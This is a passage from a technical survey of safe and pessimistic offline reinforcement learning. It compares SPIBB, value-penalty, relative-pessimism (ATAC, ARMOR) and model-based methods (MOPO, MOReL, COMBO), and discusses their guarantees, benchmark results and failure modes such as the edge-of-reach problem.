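R-MIN inverts R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that gives rarely tried actions the highest possible value so that the program will try them. Scholl and colleagues instead assign the lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ), to every state-action pair whose count does not exceed a threshold. Doing this in every round of evaluation also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to such pairs. With a lowest reward of −1 and γ = 0.95, an uncertain pair is worth −20, and a 5% risk of reaching one lowers an action's value by almost one point. If no action in a state has a count above the threshold, all of them get the same value and R-MIN has no basis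 for choosing among them, whereas SPIBB would copy the baseline.

### The comparison on random problems and Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues ran all these methods 10,000 times on each of two benchmarks: the random problems with a strong baseline (0.9), and Wet Chicken on a 5×5 river. The river has a strong current on one side and none on the other, where turbulence is so strong that the boat can drift more than three cells either way. The baseline steers for the middle of the river and paddles back once there. It picks a random action in 10% of steps, so it takes each action it does not prefer only 2% of the time.

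For each method they searched for the setting that performed best in the simulator, without regard to any guarantee.

| Method | Use of uncertainty | Setting, random problems | Setting, Wet Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | value penalty | κ = 0.05 | κ = 2 |
| DUIPI | value penalty | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.5 |
| R-MIN | value penalty | threshold 3 | threshold 3 |
| Πb-SPIBB and Π≤b-SPIBB | policy constraint | threshold 10 | threshold 7 |
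| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | policy constraint | ε = 2, δ = 1 | ε = 1, δ = 1 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | policy constraint | ε = 1, δ = 1 | ε = 0.5, δ = 1 |

The value penalties gave the best average performance, especially with large logs, and RaMDP did best in Wet Chicken. Several of the cautious methods also beat Basic RL on average, so caution with estimates based on little data can improve average performance too.

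On 1%-CVaR the order reversed, and the policy constraints did better, most clearly with little data. In the random problems only DUIPI overtook them, and only on large logs. In Wet Chicken, where the noise differs from cell to cell, DUIPI estimated the variances poorly and did badly. It had done very well in the same game in the tests of the guarantee, with logs of 500,000 steps or more. Those tests also used different settings and a different baseline, so log size may be only part of the explanation. Basic RL's 1%-CVaR in Wet Chicken was too low to fit on the graph.

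Among the policy constraints, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB came first on both measures and both benchmarks. Approx-Soft-SPIBB came second, slightly ahead of the provable version, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which therefore lost little performance at these settings. The two original SPIBB versions came last. The variance-based margin brought no significant improvement.

However, none of the tuned soft methods has a useful guarantee. With δ = 1, the guarantee can fail every time. Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the only one of the three with a proof, and even a smaller δ would not make its guarantee useful. In Wet Chicken, ε = 1 allows a loss of 800, ten times the whole range of returns. Since δ affects only the width of the margins, ε = 1.24 with δ = 0.05 would produce exactly the same policies, with 95% confidence that the loss does not exceed 990. DUIPI has no useful guarantee either, because under its own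 assumptions ξ = 0.1 means 54% confidence in each value, and ξ = 0.5 means 69%.

With the margin from the repaired theorem and a budget of ε = 2, the policy at a state in the random problems is unrestricted once each action there has 12 records. This is close to SPIBB's threshold of 10, which suggests that the soft methods gained mainly from the partial changes they allow at lower counts.

### Choosing a method

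Policy constraints best suit a company with a good baseline, a log of moderate size and no simulator. Approx-Soft-SPIBB is useful when many actions have slightly too few records to meet a reasonable threshold. To see where the new policy takes risks, the company can list the largest changes in probability from the baseline and each action's record count. If most of the expected gain comes from actions with a handful of records, the deviation budget is too large. With Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the list should also include every rare action that the policy has dropped. For example, couriers may have a reason for occasionally sending a parcel back to the depot that isn't apparent from four records.

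Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB makes sense when someone needs a numerical bound on the possible loss and the log holds very many independent trajectories. On smaller logs, a budget tight enough to give a meaningful bound yields a policy that hardly differs from the baseline. The proof for Πb-SPIBB does not require independent returns. Engelen et al. and Galesloot et al. both built their recent methods on SPIBB's hard threshold.

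RaMDP is attractive when average performance matters more than the worst case and a simulator is available for tuning. The best κ differs between problems. Even relative to the largest reward, it was ten times higher in Wet Chicken than in the random problems. A policy that keeps returning to well-known states without collecting any reward is a sign that κ is too high, and running the policy in the estimated model reveals this behavior. Retraining with κ slightly higher and slightly lower is also a useful check, because if the policy changes completely, κ is close to a value where the policy switches abruptly.

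DUIPI needs more data than the others but can then outperform them. The company can check its variances by splitting the log in half by trajectory and estimating the same policy's value on each half. If the two estimates regularly differ by much more than the computed standard errors would predict, the penalties are too small. R-MIN is the easiest to implement and is reasonable if nearly every state has at least one well-sampled action. Before using it, the company should count the states that have none, because R-MIN will steer away from them and act arbitrarily if it reaches one.

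## Optimising the gain over the baseline in the worst plausible model

SPIBB, its graded variants and the value penalties all handle uncertainty one state-action pair at a time. Petrik and colleagues instead evaluate each whole policy in every plausible model and choose the one with the best worst-case result. Which policy they choose depends on how they measure the result.

### Three ways to compare policies

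*Worst-case return* rates a policy by its return in the model where it does worst:

max over π of { min over M of ρ(π, M) }

A decision process with this objective is a *robust Markov decision process*. It is tractable when the worst case can be computed separately for each state-action pair. Each update is then the usual one, except that it first moves probability from the best next states to the worst until it has used up the margin. If holding a parcel until morning succeeds an estimated 60% of the time and the margin is 0.2, the worst case is 50%, because moving 0.1 of probability from success to failure changes both entries by 0.1, for a total of 0.2.

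Worst-case return ignores the baseline, so methods that use it need a safety test afterwards. The usual test compares the two policies in separate models. It accepts the new policy only if

min over M of ρ(π, M) > max over M of ρ(π_b, M)

and otherwise returns the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues propose a third criterion, the *worst-case gain*, which judges both policies in the same model:

max over π of { min over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ] }

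They call the negative of this gain the *baseline regret*. Later papers use the term *relative pessimism* for choosing the policy with the largest worst-case gain.

In their example, the first decision has known consequences, and the new policy earns 1 more there than the baseline. Both policies then enter a state where the reward is either −10 or +10, and the data do not show which. The table also includes a third policy, which avoids the uncertain state and always earns −5.

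| | Return if the state pays −10 | Return if it pays +10 | Worst-case return | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Avoiding the state | −5 | −5 | −5 | −15 |

Only the worst-case gain selects the new policy, which beats the baseline by 1 in both models. Worst-case return favours avoiding the state, even though doing so could give a return 15 lower than the baseline's. The safety test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, since −10 is less than 10.

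The best worst-case gain is never negative, because the baseline is one of the candidates and its gain over itself is zero in every model. If the true environment is in the plausible set, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline, without allowing for a loss ζ. When data are scarce, the guarantee stays the same but the method improves less on the baseline.

The example also helps explain why the safety test failed every time in the experiments of Laroche and colleagues. At least one state-action pair always had a margin too wide to rule anything out, which pushes the worst case of the new policy down and the best case of the baseline up. Using the worst-case gain avoids this only for uncertainty that affects both policies equally. Choosing one action over another in some state still requires enough records of both, and the margins are as wide as before.

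RaMDP is an even more cautious version of the worst-case return. In its original form, it subtracts γR_max/(1 − γ) times the margin from each reward, as if every estimation error could lead to the worst possible state. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 3.8, whereas the robust update lowers the value by only 0.095 if the possible next states are worth 1 and 0.

### Why the best policy may have to be random

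Petrik and colleagues show that maximising the worst-case gain can require a randomised policy, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy. In their example with two plausible models, the baseline takes action 1 and earns 2 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Improving a later decision raises the return of action 1 to 3 in model 1, while action 2 earns 2 in either model.

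| | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, with the later improvement | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the policy takes action 1 with probability p, it gains p in model 1 and 1 − p in model 2. The smaller of these gains is largest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. A company that insists on a fixed rule cannot guarantee any gain, however large the rewards, so no constant factor bounds the ratio between the gain guaranteed by choosing randomly and the gain guaranteed by a fixed rule. The guaranteed gain of 1/2 is an average over many decisions, and any single decision may still gain nothing.

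### How far from optimal the result can be

Petrik and colleagues bound the shortfall of their policy from the true optimum by the smaller of two numbers. One is the baseline's own shortfall, which restates the safety guarantee. The other is

(2γR_max / (1 − γ)²) · (average margin along the optimal policy + average margin along the baseline)

The averages weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the real environment. A poorly sampled action that no good policy takes has no effect on this bound, but it can make the corresponding bound for plain offline RL too loose to be useful, because that bound uses the largest margin over all states and actions.

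The bound is still loose on logs of ordinary size. With γ = 0.95, the two averages must add up to about 0.005 to keep the shortfall below a tenth of the possible range of returns. In a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, that takes roughly 7 million records for each state-action pair the two policies use. The robust method with the safety test has the same bound, although it only returns the baseline in the −10/+10 example. Scaling up the rewards in that example makes the difference arbitrarily large.

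### A hard problem and a shortcut

Computing the worst-case gain requires finding the plausible model that minimises the new policy's return minus the baseline's. This can't be done one state at a time. If both policies take the same action in a state, a bad outcome there lowers both returns. Whether it also lowers the gain depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transitions in other states.

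Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed, which would mean that, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case quickly. Their proof encodes a logical formula in the transitions, so that the difference between the policies reaches its extreme value only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. The printed proof seems to have a gap. The two policies take different actions everywhere, and the proof requires the same worst-case choice for both actions, but the plausible set in the paper allows a separate choice for each. The proof therefore seems to need a set that links the actions, and it leaves open how hard the problem is for the set they define.

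The problem becomes easy if the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, so the policy with the best worst-case gain also has the best worst-case return. Finding that policy means solving an ordinary robust decision process, which can be done in polynomial time.

The approximate algorithm treats the estimated transitions for the baseline's actions as exact. It sets the margins for those actions to zero, keeps the other margins, and solves the resulting robust problem. Petrik and colleagues argue that this is sensible because the baseline usually produced the log, so its actions have the most records, and because errors in their transitions often affect the baseline and the new policy alike. They do not prove that the resulting policy is safe.

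The courier example from the start shows how it can fail. Suppose the baseline leaves parcels next door at midday and makes evening calls, but the log comes from another policy. It contains thousands of parcels kept in the van but only the two lucky evening calls. Because the baseline makes evening calls, the algorithm treats the false estimate for them as exact, so the new policy keeps the parcel at midday, just as under plain offline RL. Optimising the exact worst-case gain would have avoided this mistake, because with only two records it remains plausible that evening calls always fail.

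### The 2016 experiments

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximate algorithm on two simulated problems, against plain offline RL, RaMDP, and worst-case return with the safety test.

The first was a model of customers using a website, with 12 stages of interaction and 3 levels of satisfaction. Actions meant to move a customer forward or back failed with a probability of 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on satisfaction. The baseline was optimal for someone who ignored satisfaction. Averaged over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm reliably beat the baseline. It also did much better than the other methods on small logs, where plain offline RL could do far worse than the baseline. A uniformly random policy produced the data, so the baseline's actions were recorded no more often than others. The first of the two reasons for the shortcut therefore can't explain the good result.

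In the second problem, the program bought and sold electricity using a battery. The physics of the battery was known, and the program had to learn only how prices moved between 10 levels. The baseline was the best policy for a version with 3 price levels. Over 5 runs, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases. But prices move the same way whatever the battery does, so it makes little sense to treat their movements as certain when the program follows the baseline and uncertain when it doesn't. In effect, the algorithm penalises departures from the baseline where price data are scarce, which may be why it worked.

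Averages over 5 or 40 runs cannot reveal rare failures. Laroche and colleagues left this algorithm out of their much larger experiments for three reasons.

They first object that treating the baseline's transitions as exact is very restrictive. If the baseline takes every action with some probability, every margin becomes zero and the method turns into plain offline RL. This is correct, and it rules out the algorithm for a company whose couriers use discretion. But Petrik and colleagues had assumed a deterministic baseline, so the objection limits where the algorithm applies and is little evidence about how it performs when the baseline is deterministic.

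Their second objection, that the algorithm needs too much computation to test for safety on anything but simple tasks, is less convincing. The approximate version solves one robust decision process, much like the Robust MDP method they included in their benchmarks.

The third objection is that the algorithm needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and this test always failed in their experiments. The published algorithm includes no test, but it has no proof of safety without one, so the objection is correct about the guarantee. It does not justify leaving out the comparison, though, because Laroche and colleagues reported results for Robust MDP and RaMDP without applying those algorithms' safety tests. SPIBB avoids this problem by searching only policies that copy the baseline where records are scarce.

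### Relative pessimism without a model: ATAC

Most later work on offline RL uses absolute pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a value penalty with no reference to a baseline. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many such methods correspond to robust decision processes with particular plausible sets. For example, several well-known model-free algorithms in effect give the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair outside the log.

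Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought the relative form to neural networks. Their algorithm, ATAC, has no model of the environment. It trains a policy against a *critic* f, a network that estimates action values. For each policy, the critic minimises

average over the log of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β · (squared Bellman error of f)

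where f(s, π) is the value of the new policy's action in a logged state and f(s, a) that of the logged action. The first term estimates the gain over the policy that produced the log, up to a constant factor. The second keeps the critic consistent with the logged rewards and transitions, and the user sets its weight β. The policy is then trained to make the estimated gain as large as possible.

The policy's true value function has no Bellman error, so if the network can represent it, the critic's objective can equal the true gain. Because the critic minimises this objective, its estimate is never above the true gain. The policy that produced the log has an estimated gain of zero for every critic. If that policy is among the candidates, the best estimated gain is at least zero, and so is the true gain of the policy that achieves it.

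This holds for any β of zero or more. With β = 0, the critic does not use rewards, and the policy can only imitate the log. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of β. A wide range is useful when there is no simulator for tuning β.

The argument assumes unlimited data. With a finite log, the guarantee allows a loss that shrinks as the log grows, and it needs a further assumption about the networks. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in reinforcement learning, a function class that contains the right function is often not enough to learn it. ATAC therefore assumes that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives a result close to some function in the class. The guarantee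 also applies only when the baseline is the policy that produced the data.

### ARMOR: any reference policy

ARMOR (adversarial model for offline reinforcement learning; Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) removed that last restriction by returning to models of the environment. The user supplies a *reference policy*, which need not have produced the log, and ARMOR looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over that reference.

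The plausible set contains every model that fits the log nearly as well as the best one. The misfit of a model is

Σ over the log of { −log P(s′ | s, a) + (predicted reward − r)² / V_max² }

and a model stays in the set if its misfit exceeds the smallest misfit by at most α. The theory sets α to a constant times ln(|𝓜|/δ), where |𝓜| is the number of candidate models. Take that constant as 1, with 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, so that α is 9.9. If the log has 400 records of holding a parcel until morning, with 60% successes, success rates from about 49% to 70% remain plausible. For an evening call that succeeded twice in two attempts, anything above 0.7% does.

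These ranges assume that the model fits everything else in the log perfectly. The allowance α covers the whole log, so a model that is far off on one action must fit the others more closely. Petrik and colleagues give each state-action pair its own margin, which also admits models that are far off on every pair at once.

The proof that ARMOR does not harm the reference policy has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is in the plausible set, provided that it is among the candidate models.
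2. The worst-case gain of any policy is then no larger than its true gain.
3. The reference policy has a gain of zero over itself in every model. If it is among the policies ARMOR can choose, the best worst-case gain is at least zero.
4. The chosen policy therefore has a true gain of at least zero.

None of the steps requires the log to cover the reference policy. A larger α is also safe, since it only adds models, but it may reduce the improvement.

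*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. Ordinary offline RL learns to go left. ARMOR has to consider models in which the reward at the right end is 1. In those models, going left gets 0.9 less reward than the reference policy, so ARMOR follows the reference policy and goes right.

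ARMOR would do the same if the right end gave no reward. Both ARMOR and the reference policy would then earn 0, so the guarantee would hold even though the agent gave up a guaranteed reward of 0.1. Where the log has no data, relative pessimism favours the reference policy whether it is good or poor.

A second theorem compares ARMOR with any other policy, including the best. The shortfall is at most of the order of

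( √C(other policy) + √C(reference) ) · V_max / (1 − γ) · √( ln(|𝓜|/δ) / n )

where n is the number of logged transitions and C measures how much larger a model's error can be along a policy's path than on the log. C is 1 for the policy that produced the data. ARMOR can therefore approach the best policy only if the log covers both that policy and the reference well. If no candidate model matches the environment exactly, both theorems lose an amount that depends on the mismatch.

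### The training loop

With neural networks, nobody can list the plausible models, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the limit α with weights and train both sides by gradient descent. The networks are a policy, one model of the environment and two critics. After an initial phase that fits the model to the log, each round works as follows:

1. Draw state-action pairs from the log and from a store of simulated experience, and let the model predict the rewards and next states.
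2. Adjust the model and the critics together to make the policy's gain over the reference look small. A penalty keeps the critics consistent with the model and the model consistent with the log.
3. Adjust the policy to make the gain look large, with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller.
4. Run both the policy and the reference in the model, starting from logged states, and add the results to the store.

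The small learning rate in step 3 lets the adversary (the model and critics) keep up with the policy. If the penalty for misfitting the log is zero, the adversary can choose any environment, and the policy can be sure of doing no worse than the reference only by imitating it. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed this on three logs of expert behaviour, where ARMOR's scores were within one point of those from direct imitation.

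Proofs that assume an exact solution do not cover this procedure. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak. The adversary then misses the worst model, and the policy update favours policies whose value is overestimated, as in plain offline RL. After training, one could freeze the policy and restart the adversary several times from different initial values. If it finds a well-fitting model in which the policy performs worse than the reference, training did not solve the optimisation problem, but finding none doesn't prove the policy safe.

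### Benchmark results as of 2023

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. No reference policy was given, so ARMOR used one trained to imitate the log. The table gives average scores over three walking and running robots. RAMBO also trains an adversarial model, but to minimise the policy's absolute return. CQL and IQL are widely used model-free methods.

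| Data from | ARMOR | ATAC | RAMBO | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained policy | 82.1 | 76.2 | 85.8 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| The training history of such a policy | 77.7 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 42.5 | 70.9 |
| A half-trained policy and an expert | 103.0 | 107.0 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 95.9 |
| Average | 87.6 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 67.2 | 77.0 |

ARMOR was thus competitive, but on average no better than the simpler ATAC. The scores of the other methods come from their own papers, so small differences mean little. In tasks where a simulated hand had to use a hammer, open a door or move a ball, ARMOR scored below 7 with logs from humans or from a policy imitating them, and no other method scored above 10.

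A version that fitted its model to the data without adversarial training scored almost as well on many of the logs, though its results varied more. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the adversarial critics alone supplied enough pessimism. Good scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that the adversarial model helps.

The safety test used 14 logs and a near-expert reference policy that often took actions missing from the log. ARMOR did at least as well as the reference on all 14 logs and strictly better on 5. On 12 of them, the reference outperformed the policy ARMOR learned from the log alone, so using the reference improved ARMOR's result in those cases.

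However, "no worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped, and each came from only four or eight training runs (the paper gives both numbers). Noisy results make that criterion easier to meet. The runs also reused the same logs, so they do not measure the risk of drawing an unlucky log, which is what δ refers to. The policy started as the reference plus a learned correction. When it started from an imitation of the reference instead, performance on some tasks fell far below the reference, so the safety seen in practice depends a good deal on the starting point, which the proof does not use.

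### Choosing the reference

Relative pessimism cannot improve every policy. Xie and colleagues prove that if the reference is optimal in at least one plausible model, no policy has a positive worst-case gain over it, because none can beat it in that model. A company that used a policy from plain offline RL as ARMOR's reference would get no guaranteed improvement, even if that policy relied on two lucky evening calls. Running ARMOR again on its own output would not guarantee any further improvement either.

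The method's objective therefore depends on the choice of reference. Suppose policy A returns 0.5 in both of two plausible models, and policy B returns 0.4 in one and 1.0 in the other. Maximising worst-case return favours A. Minimising the largest shortfall from the better policy in each model favours B, whose shortfall is at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 for A. Relative pessimism keeps whichever policy is the reference, since switching from A to B could lose 0.1 and switching from B to A could lose 0.5. Xie and colleagues argue that none of these aims is better than the others, because they answer different questions. Determining which model is right would require more exploration, which a fixed log does not allow.

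ARMOR's score depended heavily on the reference in the experiments. On a log from a half-trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, it scored 101.4 with an imitation of the log as its reference. With a reference that acted randomly and scored 1.2, it scored between 1.3 and 40.8 across ten values of β. It never did worse than the random reference, consistent with the guarantee, but even its best score was less than half of what it achieved with the imitation. A company with a sound current practice should use that practice as the reference. If the practice is poor, an imitation of the best couriers in the log may be a better choice, although the guarantee then applies to the imitation.

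## Training on rollouts from a learned dynamics model

ARMOR keeps changing its model of the environment while it trains the policy. Most model-based offline RL methods simply fit a model to the log once and then train the policy on *rollouts*, sequences of states and actions that the model generates in place of the real environment.

### What a model adds to the log

SPIBB's estimated model is a table of frequencies, so it has no information about state-action pairs that are missing from the log. A neural network that predicts the next state and reward can fill these gaps. Suppose couriers have made evening calls at offices and shops, but never at shops on a Friday. A network that takes the address type and the day as separate inputs can still make a prediction for shops on Fridays. The prediction is good if Fridays affect shops the same way they affect offices, but the log has no data to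 check this.

Model-free methods train their value estimates only in logged states, whereas a model rollout can enter an unlogged state and continue from there. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives two more reasons for using a model: every logged transition helps to train it, even if rewards are rare, and predicting the next state is ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable than fitting values to other estimated values.

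To test this, they took logs of simulated robots learning to run and replaced the rewards with those for a different task. When a two-legged robot had to jump, the best logged trajectory scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, and the best model-free method scored 1,070. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO's advantage was much smaller. It scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best logged trajectory and 2,333 for the best model-free method.

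Training on model rollouts favours actions with high predicted returns, including those whose returns the model overestimates. Errors also build up along a rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each step has a 1% chance of producing an impossible state, about 5% of five-step rollouts and 63% of hundred-step rollouts contain one.

### The training loop

Most of these methods adapt MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an algorithm for online learning:

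1. Fit an *ensemble* to the log, meaning several networks trained separately on the same task. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Draw starting states from anywhere in the log. If every rollout began at the start of an episode, few would reach later states accurately.
3. Let the current policy act in the model for k steps, where k is usually small, and store the results.
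4. Where the model seems unreliable, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward or end the rollout.
5. Update the Q function and the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated transitions, then return to step 2.

The share of logged transitions in the mixture, f, varies widely. Early methods often used 5%, while *DOMAIN* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used 50%.

### Penalising rewards: MOPO

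MOPO trains the policy on the penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and u estimates the model's error. The formula comes from comparing a policy's return in the model with its return in reality. The difference is a discounted sum, along the policy's path through the model, of the errors in value that wrong next states cause. If u(s, a) is at least the distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, each of these errors is at most u(s, a) · R_max/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γR_max/(1 − γ) then makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return.

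This is RaMDP's original penalty with a different error estimate, and it is just as severe. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1.

In practice, nobody can compute an upper bound on a neural network's error without knowing the true environment. MOPO instead sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and the user chooses λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also doesn't separate randomness in the outcome from uncertainty due to scarce data. If evening calls succeed half the time, the predicted standard deviation stays large even with 10,000 records. But if the data contain only two evening calls and both happened to succeed, the networks may predict success with a standard deviation near zero.

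The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as based on disagreement between the networks. The original formula does not use disagreement, although disagreement is a better measure of missing data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses the penalty, combining it with a newer kind of model to train controllers for real robots.

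### Halting in unknown regions: MOReL

Kidambi and colleagues published MOReL at about the same time as MOPO. As He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains, it measures how far apart the networks' predictions are:

disagreement(s, a) = max over i, j of the expected distance between s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ

where s′ᵢ is the next state that network i predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, receives a fixed negative reward and never leaves. This resembles R-MIN, with disagreement in place of a count. Under MOPO, a policy may cross a small uncertain region if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalty. Under MOReL, entering that region ends the rollout.

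### Lowering values: COMBO and DOMAIN

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that such uncertainty estimates are too unreliable. On the jumping and angled-running tasks, they compared MOPO's estimate with the model's actual error and found that it predicted the error poorly. COMBO does without an estimate. It lowers Q on simulated state-action pairs and raises it on logged ones. If the rollouts come from the current policy and Q is a table, each update is

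Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′) − β · [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / [f · d(s, a) + (1 − f) · ρ(s, a)]

where ρ and d are the pair's shares of the rollouts and of the log, and the user sets β. Take f = 0.5. A pair that makes up 2% of the rollouts but only 0.1% of the log loses 1.8β. A pair with 1% of the rollouts and 3% of the log gains β. Any simulated pair that is absent from the log loses 2β, whether the model predicts it well or badly.

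DOMAIN makes the penalty depend on the model's error. It trains two classifiers to tell logged transitions from simulated ones. One uses the state, action and next state, and the other uses only the state and action. Comparing their outputs gives an estimate of how much more likely a next state is in the model than in reality. But the classifiers have no real examples in regions the log does not cover, so their estimates there are extrapolations too. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.8% on the D4RL benchmark.

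COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. The D4RL scores in the COMBO paper, averaged over 12 logs, are 66.8 for COMBO, 64.4 for MOReL and 36.7 for MOPO. However, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists an average of 70.3 for MOPO, with COMBO still at 66.8. The original ranking is therefore weak evidence that COMBO's approach is better.

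### What the improvement theorems assume

All of these methods come with a theorem that resembles SPIBB's guarantee, or implies something like it. The theorems for MOReL and MOPO both require a reliable estimate of the model's error. MOPO's theorem implies that the new policy loses at most

ζ = 2λ · (discounted sum of u along the baseline's path in the model)

The theorem has no failure probability δ because it assumes that u bounds the error at every state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and an average u of 0.01 along the path, ζ is 198, while returns span at most 200. ζ is computable from a given u, but the bound may not hold if u underestimates the error.

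COMBO's theorem includes a failure probability. Apart from constants and smaller terms, its allowed loss is

ζ = γf/(1 − γ)² · (sampling error) + γ(1 − f)/(1 − γ)² · (model error) − βC/(1 − γ)

The sampling error is an average over the states that the new policy visits in the real environment, which are unknown before deployment. The quantity averaged is √(|A|/N(s)) multiplied by a measure of how far the new policy departs from the baseline in that state. If the new policy visits a state with no logged data and departs from the baseline there, the sampling error is infinite unless f is zero, yet reaching such states is a main reason for using a model.

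The model error is the distance between the learned model and the frequencies in the log. A company could compute it for a small problem whose states fit in a table. When states are continuous, a state-action pair rarely occurs twice, so the frequencies usually put all the probability on a single recorded next state. The distance from a smooth prediction is then always the maximum.

The last term represents the new policy's gain in the model. Because the policy maximises the penalised return, it incurs a larger penalty than the baseline only if its reward in the model rises by at least as much. The theorem assumes that the difference in penalties is at least some positive C. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable because the baseline's rollouts should resemble the log, and they suggest that a large enough β will outweigh the two error terms. But raising β cannot guarantee an improvement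 by itself, because C must shrink as β grows to keep the gain in the model within the range of possible returns.

DOMAIN's theorem uses ζ for a guaranteed gain instead of an allowed loss, and f for the share of simulated data. In the notation used here, it has the same three parts. Its model-error term is the difference between the learned model and the true environment, averaged over the path the new policy takes in the true environment. Neither the difference nor the path can be determined from the log. The theorem also multiplies transition errors by 1/(1 − γ) only once. MOPO and COMBO do so twice because a wrong next state affects all later rewards, so DOMAIN's printed bound may be too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

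By contrast, a company can compute SPIBB's ζ from the log and see whether it is too large to be informative, as it usually is. SPIBB also limits the policy directly by copying the baseline where records are scarce. Neither MOPO nor COMBO does this, so a "safe improvement" theorem for one of them does not replace SPIBB's constraint.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model errors were the only problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. If they were, this change would lead to a better policy. The table gives average D4RL scores over three logs per robot. MOBILE uses an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

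| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's penalty is zero, so the result also applies to other methods whose penalties vanish when the model is exact. Sims and colleagues write that these methods fail completely, which matches the results on Walker2d and most of those on Hopper, but not those on HalfCheetah.

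The cause is the limit on rollout length. Suppose rollouts last two steps, and a parcel can reach a certain depot only on the second. The depot appears in the training data as a next state, but never as a state where the policy acts. Updates for earlier states use the depot's estimated value, but no update corrects that estimate. If the network estimates the depot's value as 5, although no delivery is worth more than 1, the policy learns to send parcels there.

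An *edge-of-reach* state is one that some policy can reach from a logged state in k steps, but no policy can reach in fewer. It causes the same kind of extrapolation error as an unlogged action in model-free learning. In the failed runs, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. The Q values would have been correct only if the rewards had been around 100 million.

To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a simple problem in which a point moves across a plane, again with perfect dynamics. Episodes lasted 30 steps but rollouts only 10. Performance first improved, then collapsed as the policy headed for edge-of-reach states and ignored the rewards. Supplying the correct values at those states alone prevented the collapse, although they made up 0.4% of the states in training.

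RAVL trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their values for the next state. Their values differ most for states the networks have never trained on, so this mainly lowers the values of those states. Uncertainty penalties happen to have a similar effect, because the model also tends to be less certain far from the logged data. Improving the model could therefore shrink the penalties and lead to a worse policy.

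The learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominated. Sims and colleagues recommend combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty when model errors are also significant.

### Long rollouts and Bayesian averaging

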